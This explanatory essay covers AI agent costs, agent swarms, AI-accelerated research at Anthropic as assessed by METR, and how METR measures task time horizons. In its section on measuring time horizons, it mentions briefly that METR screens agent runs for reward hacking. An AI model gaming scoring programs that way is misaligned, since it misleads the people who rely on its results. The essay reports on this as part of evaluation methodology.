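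Repeating a long run until it succeeds is a poor substitute for a more reliable agent. Ord, in *The Scaling Series*, found that a simple rule fits METR's results on software tasks: an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length $T$, its success rate on tasks of length $t$ is $2^{-t/T}$. A user then needs $2^{t/T}$ attempts on average, and each attempt costs more the longer the task is, so

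$$\text{expected cost} = c\,t \times 2^{t/T}$$

where $c$ is the cost per hour of task length. The table compares this with splitting the task into pieces of length $T$ and checking each piece before going on. One unit is the cost of a single attempt at a task of length $T$.

| Task length | Cost with one check at the end | Cost with a check after each piece |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 2 | 2 |
| $2T$ | 8 | 4 |
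| $5T$ | 160 | 10 |
| $10T$ | 10,240 | 20 |

Real agents sometimes notice their own mistakes, so the middle column understates how well the best agents do. But the table shows why checks along the way matter so much, and why long runs have helped most in programming and computer security.

### Ten times the tokens or ten times the hours

In autumn 2026, Ord asked whether ten times as many tokens help an AI model as much as ten times as many hours help a person. Time horizons are one way to compare these gains, because a person with ten times as many hours can by definition do a task ten times as long.

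AISI estimated the length of security task that the best models complete 80% of the time. It rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. A 20-fold increase in tokens therefore gave a sevenfold increase in task length, which corresponds to an exponent of

$$\frac{\log 7}{\log 20} \approx 0.65$$

At that rate, a model given ten times as many tokens can do tasks about 4.5 times as long, so models gain less than people do from a larger token budget. These figures are rough and cover one field, but the gains are much larger than those of older agents, whose performance stayed flat as the budget grew. A rising budget can also make progress look faster. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from it.

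The comparison has been much worse for AI on open-ended improvement. METR (2026) studied NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then looked for the budget above which people achieve more per dollar than agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts that budget in the low thousands of dollars for the best agents, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole project. Agents gave good value for small improvements and then ran out of useful ideas. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger ones have come out since.

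### Swarms of agents

If one agent stops making progress, a developer can run many at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* explains that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Earlier attempts to make agents cooperate relied on fixed roles and hierarchies and didn't work very well.

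Part of a group of agents' advantage is that it uses more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Anthropic's research tool, whose group of agents used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. A group also gets around the limit on how much text one model can take in at once. When a single agent's work gets too long, its software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which loses some details.

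Ord thinks this could decide when swarms are worth using. GPT-5.6 Sol can take in a million tokens, and Ord guesses that the returns to a longer chain of thought fall somewhat beyond that point, which could make a swarm competitive. But the agents in a swarm also have to summarise their work for each other, because ten agents that each think for 900,000 tokens can't all read one another's full reasoning. A swarm may therefore lose much the same information as one agent that summarises its own earlier reasoning.

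Speed is a clearer benefit. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents finish many problems sooner, but that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If a tenth of a project has to be done step by step, even 10,000 agents can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one. Naam acknowledges that experimental data is scarce, and agents trained to cooperate may do better than the older groups tested so far. OpenAI's result shows what a swarm can do in mathematics, where agents can reliably check each other's findings, but it is weak evidence about work without such checks.

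### What the best agents cost

In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether METR's rising time horizons reflected better value or just more spending. Ord divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the time a person would take to do it, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a software engineer's $120 an hour.

Each model had a budget at which its hourly rate was lowest. These lowest rates ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Beyond that point, a 10% increase in spending bought less than a 10% increase in task length. Grok 4's rate rose to $13 an hour as its curve began to level off, and o3's reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could manage. Since o3 failed half of those tasks, the cost per success was

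$$\frac{\$350 \times 1.5}{0.5} = \$1{,}050$$

compared with $180 for the engineer.

Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, both at their cheapest and near their limits. Ord concluded that the cost of the best agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If so, METR's trend increasingly shows what is possible regardless of price, and practical use will fall further behind it.

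Answering a reader's question in February 2026, Ord acknowledged that the evidence was weak and the trend noisy. The evidence came from a chart with only a few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high.

AISI's figures from March 2026 are more encouraging. With a limit of 50 million tokens, its runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, the cost of half an hour of the engineer's time. AISI tested newer models on different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but its figures show that very long runs can be cheap, at least in computer security. AISI also expects cost per success to fall at first as the budget grows, then rise again as agents use more tokens on runs that have already gone wrong.

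Redwood Research pointed out that an agent taking on larger tasks can cost more in total without costing more per hour. Redwood suspects that most progress during 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by using much more compute relative to the cost of human work.

### How fast the price falls

Ord's comparison used models that were among the best when they were released, so it doesn't show how the price of the same ability changes afterwards. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months,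 or about fivefold a year.

Costs are falling partly because developers train smaller models on the answers of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and produce each token with less computation. New chips also do more work per dollar.

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. The table extends the example to three years and adds a case where the cost falls more slowly.

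| Years after the first success | Price falling tenfold a year | Price falling fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $500 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $50 | $400 |

An engineer who charges $120 an hour and could do the job in a 40-hour week would cost $4,800. The AI would match that price after about 12 months in the faster case and 17 months in the slower one.

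Epoch AI warns that the fall in prices could slow. Models below a certain size probably can't be capable general agents, however well they are trained. Small models trained on a larger model's answers also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the price of a dependable agent may be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

### Early access or a lasting expense

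Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, since Ord is describing the newest abilities and Epoch AI is describing what happens to their price later. METR's review quotes a study by Gundlach and colleagues that found both patterns, with a fixed level of capability getting much cheaper while the best performance kept requiring more spending. The effect on practical use depends on whether the price of a given capability falls faster than the spending needed for the best performance rises.

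Suppose that each year's newest abilities cost $r$ times as much, relative to human work, as the previous year's did when they were new. Suppose also that the price of any given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year. Each new generation then takes $\log r/\log g$ years longer than the last to become as cheap as a person. Affordable AI still improves, but more slowly than the best AI:

$$\frac{\text{pace of affordable AI}}{\text{pace of the best AI}} = \frac{1}{1 + \log r/\log g}$$

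| Yearly rise in the relative cost of new abilities ($r$) | Price falls tenfold a year | Fivefold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Twofold | 77% | 70% | 50% |
| Threefold | 68% | 59% | 39% |

Even if Ord is right that new AI abilities are getting more expensive relative to human labor, affordable AI would still improve at more than half the pace of the best models, as long as prices fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates. If prices fell only twofold a year, the gap between the two rates of improvement would be much more serious. Nobody has a good estimate of $r$, and Ord's data are too noisy to provide one.

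Computing capacity could hold back widespread use even if prices fall. Epoch AI estimated that agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. If the longest tasks that agents can do grow tenfold a year, and the tokens they need grow in proportion, companies could run only about half as many of those tasks as the year before. More efficient models would ease the shortage. Without them, companies could still run thousands of agents on a few important problems but couldn't offer the same service to every customer. Ord expects inference to reach this limit and thinks companies will then shift some effort back to pre-training.

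High costs matter less when a result has lasting value, such as a mathematical proof, which only has to be paid for once. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI's model used an average of three hours of high-end computing on each open mathematics problem.

On present evidence, longer thinking time mostly makes abilities available a year or two earlier in work that a program can check easily. It helps much less with work that lacks a good check, where the gains level off no matter how cheap tokens become.

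## Whether AI-assisted research makes the gains compound

Better methods can offset the rising cost of RL and thinking time, and AI models now help researchers look for them. If better models find better methods faster, each improvement could speed up the next. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own AI. But this would be compounding in the strict sense only if the pace doubled again, and it may instead hold steady or fall.

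### A simple model of the loop

Economists often describe research with an equation that *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies to AI:

$$\dot{A} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is capability, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, and $E$ is research effort. A larger $\lambda$ means extra effort helps more, and a larger $\beta$ means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing $\dot{A}$ by $A$ gives the growth rate, $g = E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This rate most closely matches points per year on the ECI, where linear growth has coincided with exponential growth in time horizons.

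With constant effort, $g$ falls as capability rises, because the easy ideas run out. A single increase in effort therefore speeds up progress only for a while, and effort has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

AI can make it grow. Suppose effort combines labour $L$ with compute for experiments $K$, so that $E = L^{a}K^{1-a}$, and suppose AI does the research, so that labour rises in proportion to capability. What happens next depends on one number, the strength of the feedback:

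$$\rho = \frac{a\lambda}{\beta}$$

| Feedback strength | Fixed compute for experiments | Compute growing by the same factor each year |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ below 1 | The growth rate fades | The growth rate settles at a constant level |
| $\rho$ equal to 1 | The growth rate stays constant | The growth rate keeps rising but is finite on every date |
| $\rho$ above 1 | The growth rate rises without limit by a certain date | The same, but sooner |

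The middle column is the strict test of compounding because it holds the developer's inputs fixed. This example assumes that $\beta = 1$, $\lambda = 1.5$ and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If compute for experiments doesn't matter ($a = 1$), the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about three and a half years. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that $a$ is about 0.55. With that value, $\rho$ is only 0.83 and the next three doublings take 13.5, 15.3 and 17.3 months, so the need for experiments makes progress slow down instead of speeding up.

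Real companies keep adding compute, so the right-hand column is closer to their situation. When $\rho$ is below 1, the growth rate ends up at $1/(1-\rho)$ times what growing compute would give with a fixed research staff. At $\rho = 0.5$, half the strength an explosion requires, that is exactly double. Each gain leads to another half its size, then one a quarter its size, then an eighth, and so on, bringing the total to twice the original gain. Such a loop could therefore double a company's pace permanently, but the pace would then stop rising.

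### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

The formula for $E$ generously assumes that extra labour always helps, however scarce compute is. The study behind InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), co-written by Geoffrey Hinton and senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others, argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the leading models. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in labour, which would raise research effort about 45-fold with $a = 0.55$ and no extra compute. But if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and extra labour can't shorten the wait, the project could go at most twice as fast.

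*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help each other, plus an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

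The main version of their model assumes there are no bottlenecks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on the same work, explains that with bottlenecks, the growth caused by AI trails off. Each further unit of AI labour on the tasks it can do adds less, because progress increasingly depends on the tasks that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The column adds that a feedback loop only just strong enough to cause explosive growth might take many decades to do so.

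For a forecast of the next year or two, how fast AI is removing bottlenecks matters more than whether they exist. Automating tasks that people do now would help remove them. It is harder to see how AI could remove the wait for a large training run, except by finding ways to learn as much from smaller runs.

### The time it takes to go round

The equation also assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next. In practice, a developer has to train a model, test it and give it to researchers, who then need time to discover something with it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines how explosive growth can be. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Economics-inspired models have therefore made infinite growth look easier to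 reach than it is.

If each generation of AI takes six months to develop, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, capability rises 1,024-fold in two years. This growth is faster than exponential, but capability remains finite on every future date. If the generations instead take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, an unlimited number fit into a single year. Capability then grows without limit within that year, even if each generation adds only the same small amount.

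Developers' training runs have so far been getting longer, which works against the second pattern. But developers can update a model by RL without repeating pre-training, which makes some cycles of the loop much shorter. Ord's result is also less reassuring than it may sound, because even the first pattern would be fast enough to overwhelm most plans. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, but he still found one credible.

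### What eight times as much code implies

Before METR's assessment, outsiders had to rely mostly on what companies said about their own productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It added that this figure almost certainly overstated the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

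Kwa's note estimates what the figure says about research. If coding used to take up a share $s$ of a researcher's time, code output has risen by a factor $M$, and the rest of the work is no faster, then the researcher's total output rises by

$$U = M^{s} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

when coding took half the time. One might expect the answer to depend heavily on whether more code can make up for less of everything else, but it hardly does. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time to other work, so they must be coding extremely fast (about 23 times as fast per hour, in one of Kwa's cases) to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they will be coding most of the day, and a speed-up of less than five times is enough. Either way, total output rises between 2.7 and 3 times.

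The quality of the code makes more difference. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI code is also nearly twice as verbose as human code, the estimate falls to about 2. People may also write code they would not otherwise have bothered with, or overuse AI because they enjoy working with it. Allowing for all this, Kwa settled on about 2.5, though others at METR disagreed with the approach.

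Research depends on chips as well as researchers, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up a company's research by less than 2.5 times. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the speedup is $2.5^{0.55}$, or about 1.7 times, and doubling the pace would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive. This explains how Anthropic could say in April that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace even though its engineers were producing so much more code. Kwa thought the doubling might come within the next year or so.

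Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the level is open to doubt, but rating errors alone can't easily explain such a large rise in five months. The share doesn't measure speed, however. If the 26% was typical of the work and took no human time, and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would get done 1.35 times as fast. If Anthropic's progress has really doubled, most of the benefit must come from elsewhere, presumably from Claude's help with the work that people still lead.

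### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI-assisted research has started to make the gains compound. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pre-training, RL and training compute, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

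Its main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within the team, though most members accepted the doubling.

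METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had done so before the speed-up too. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. If we take 80% literally and the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

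METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most important finding for compounding, but METR had little confidence in it because its picture changed several times as more detailed information came in. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers said they had seen "signs of life".

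These conclusions are hard for others to check because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the details on bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details would help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

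The scores also cover only well-specified tasks at one company, on benchmarks that Anthropic's best models have nearly mastered. METR lists reasons why the true acceleration might be smaller, such as unusually slow progress at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025. METR also notes that it might be larger, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew. For example, Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found scores in mathematics had not sped up much even while AI was solving some of the subject's most famous problems.

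Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August it said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic then wrote in a stock-market filing that it might imminently meet its definition. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had.

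### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

Anthropic's employees describe a far larger effect than METR measured. In informal polls and interviews, those using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

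Such answers are weak evidence. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic used a staff survey in an earlier risk report, and METR replied in May 2026 that little could be learned from the results because of the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the questions, and people's difficulty in judging such things.

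But the two figures don't contradict each other. Suppose that half of the time it takes to improve a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on things it can't speed up, such as waiting for training runs. The whole process then becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

times as fast, close to METR's estimate.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also starts from a doubling in the pace of AI progress and reaches a similar number with a different calculation. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, doubling total progress requires three times their previous pace if they used to provide half of all progress, or 2.5 times if they used to provide two thirds. Finding methods takes both labour and compute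 for experiments. If these matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly six to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up in labour may now be about ten times.

The two calculations give similar results for the present but very different ones for what comes next. In the first, Anthropic already has nearly all the speed-up it can get. If AI made the same half of the work 24 times as fast instead of 12, the total speed-up would rise only from 1.85 to 1.92, and even if AI did that half instantly, the total would reach only 2. In Cotra's version, doubling the speed of labour again would raise the rate of finding new methods by about 40%, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation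 leads to superintelligence within a year.

The polls give some reason to doubt the strict version of the first calculation. That version implies that the rise from 6 to 12 times increased the overall research speed-up only from 1.71 to 1.85 times, whereas METR saw signs that some growth rates were still increasing. However, METR could not describe those signs in public, and the difference between two informal polls is weak evidence.

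### Other explanations for the faster pace

Ord accepts that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but he attributes part of the rise to a one-time jump, which usually happens when a training run is much larger than earlier ones, as Claude Mythos's was. If we allow for that jump, the scores afterwards rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

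dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits well, provided that the line also gets about 1.6 times as steep. This seems a sensible compromise. METR's finding on training compute doesn't exclude a jump, since compute can grow at the usual average rate and still arrive in large steps. It does make it hard to explain the steeper line after Mythos by compute alone. dprkay also noticed that two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor.

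The most interesting rival explanation is that Anthropic got its boost from RL later than OpenAI did. The leading score on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. On this view, the doubling of Anthropic's pace would also be a one-time gain.

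This explanation has two problems. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, so RL's main effect on the trend would have to have come more than half a year later. METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on RL and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI assistance. But METR allows that other factors were important when the acceleration started, so RL could have contributed then and AI assistance since.

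METR's estimate of the speed-up also fell, to 1.4, when it added models from all developers. The estimate for Anthropic alone may have been higher because Anthropic was catching up, or because it tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

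| Estimate of Anthropic's recent pace | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |
| METR, from AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, after a jump at Mythos | 1.6 |
| Ord, after a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |

All of these are above 1, so the disagreement is mostly about the size and cause of the acceleration. Sceptics of an explosion can accept an acceleration too. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the simple model, that would mean $\beta$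 is above zero, which lowers the feedback strength but doesn't show whether it is above or below 1.

Naam gives another warning in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI has published figures on the length of real internal tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time, and from June to October this length grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. A company could therefore see rapid progress on its benchmarks while its own research, which consists of messier tasks, benefited much less. Compounding depends on AI speeding up those messier tasks. But the figures cover only OpenAI, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

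### Why the public trend can look straight

Epoch AI's public index has shown no clear acceleration since the one in 2024. This is compatible with METR's finding, partly because METR could count models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training its Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company did not intend to release Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and one could still argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos.

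However, a fixed delay before release can't hide an acceleration for long. If a company's models improve by 28 points a year and it always waits three months to release them, its public models are 7 points behind its best ones but improve at the same rate. For the public trend to stay straight while internal progress accelerates, the company has to keep lengthening the delay or stop releasing its best models.

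The other reason is that the public trend follows whichever company is ahead. If the leader improves by 14 points a year, and a rival 7 points behind speeds up from 14 points a year to 28, the top score keeps rising at 14 points a year for another six months and steepens only when the rival catches up. Claude Fable 5.2's high score in November would fit the start of such an acceleration, though it was still within the range that Epoch AI's steady trend allowed.

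### Telling one doubling from a continuing loop

It will take a while to tell from AECI scores alone which kind of acceleration this is. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If that pace holds, Anthropic's models will gain 14.5 points in the next six months. If the pace doubles every year, they will gain about 17. The difference is no larger than the usual uncertainty in a single model's score. After a full year the gains would be 29 and 42 points, a difference that is much easier to detect, but by then most of another doubling would have happened if the faster loop is real.

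Evidence from inside the company could answer this sooner. If researchers' productivity keeps rising but the overall pace stays at about twice the old one, experiments or some other bottleneck is probably limiting progress. If the pace rises with productivity, the feedback loop is getting past those bottlenecks. A slowdown in compute growth would be an even better test, because progress driven by compute would slow too, while a loop strong enough to compound would keep speeding up. Researchers could also track how long a new model takes to help produce a better one, because Ord's result shows that the most extreme outcomes depend critically on this interval.

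As long as AI mainly helps people carry out their own ideas, the time people need to choose and judge experiments also limits the gain. An AI that chose good experiments by itself could ease that limit and might also get more out of each chip. We can't tell from Anthropic's 26% whether this has begun, because the figure counts work that Claude leads but doesn't measure how much that work improves the next model.

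In November McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". A breakdown of progress by labour, compute and method over several generations of models would be the most useful thing it could include, because outsiders could then estimate the strength of the feedback. Anthropic removed this sort of detail from METR's report.

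## Whether the measures can still show what is happening

People outside the leading AI companies can't see most of the data that METR saw at Anthropic, so they judge the pace of progress mainly from public tests. The best known is METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, but by spring the best models were again too strong for it. Reinforcement learning also makes progress harder to measure because it trains models to get high scores, which they can sometimes do without getting better at the work.

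### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first pays professionals in programming, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

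An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores them. METR searches the results for reward hacking, and people review the suspicious runs before the scores become final. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. If $t$ is the time a human expert needs, the agent's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

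where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, not the time a model can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

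The human times also come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. Someone who already knows the project would often need much less time. METR also wants tasks whose steps depend on each other, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once.

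### How much the doubling time matters

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and gave a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. The early-2026 forecast of a slowdown in RL used a doubling time of about three and a half months for the most recent models.

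If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ a year. The last column below covers growth from 12 hours (METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026) to 2,000 hours (about a year of full-time work).

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from 12 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 52 months |
| 4.3 months | 7-fold | 32 months |
| 3.5 months | 11-fold | 26 months |

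A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of three and a half months instead of seven therefore expects the same milestone more than two years earlier. METR's fit to only the models released since 2024 gave an even shorter doubling time of 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

Some of the revision to METR's doubling time came from the change in tasks rather than from the models. On the old tasks, the time horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time is within the old one's margin of error, but it raises estimated growth from 4.6-fold a year to 7-fold.

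Another problem is that the logarithmic scale counts every tenfold increase in task length as equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked this assumption with results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. Tasks hardly got more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

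This makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look too fast, since the best models were then crossing the flat, easy stretch. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. The later rise to 12 hours was in a range where each tenfold increase is harder, so correcting for the flat stretch would make the acceleration since o1 look larger.

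Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in these times included, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, and counting the attempts that people failed raised them by 28–47%.

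The measured trend could still be wrong if METR happened to time stronger professionals on the harder tasks. Those times would then be too short, and the horizons estimated for recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Too few long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if it has both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By 2026 it was short of tasks that models couldn't do. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 had estimated times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded task set as nearly saturated a month after the set's release.

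The table gives METR's estimates for several leading models. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on The Decoder's coverage.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
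| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR treats any result above 16 hours as unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long. A model with an even chance of solving each one would solve between one and four of them about 94% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of whether its true chance is 30%, 50% or 70%. Six attempts at each task don't help much if the model tends to solve a given task either every time or never.

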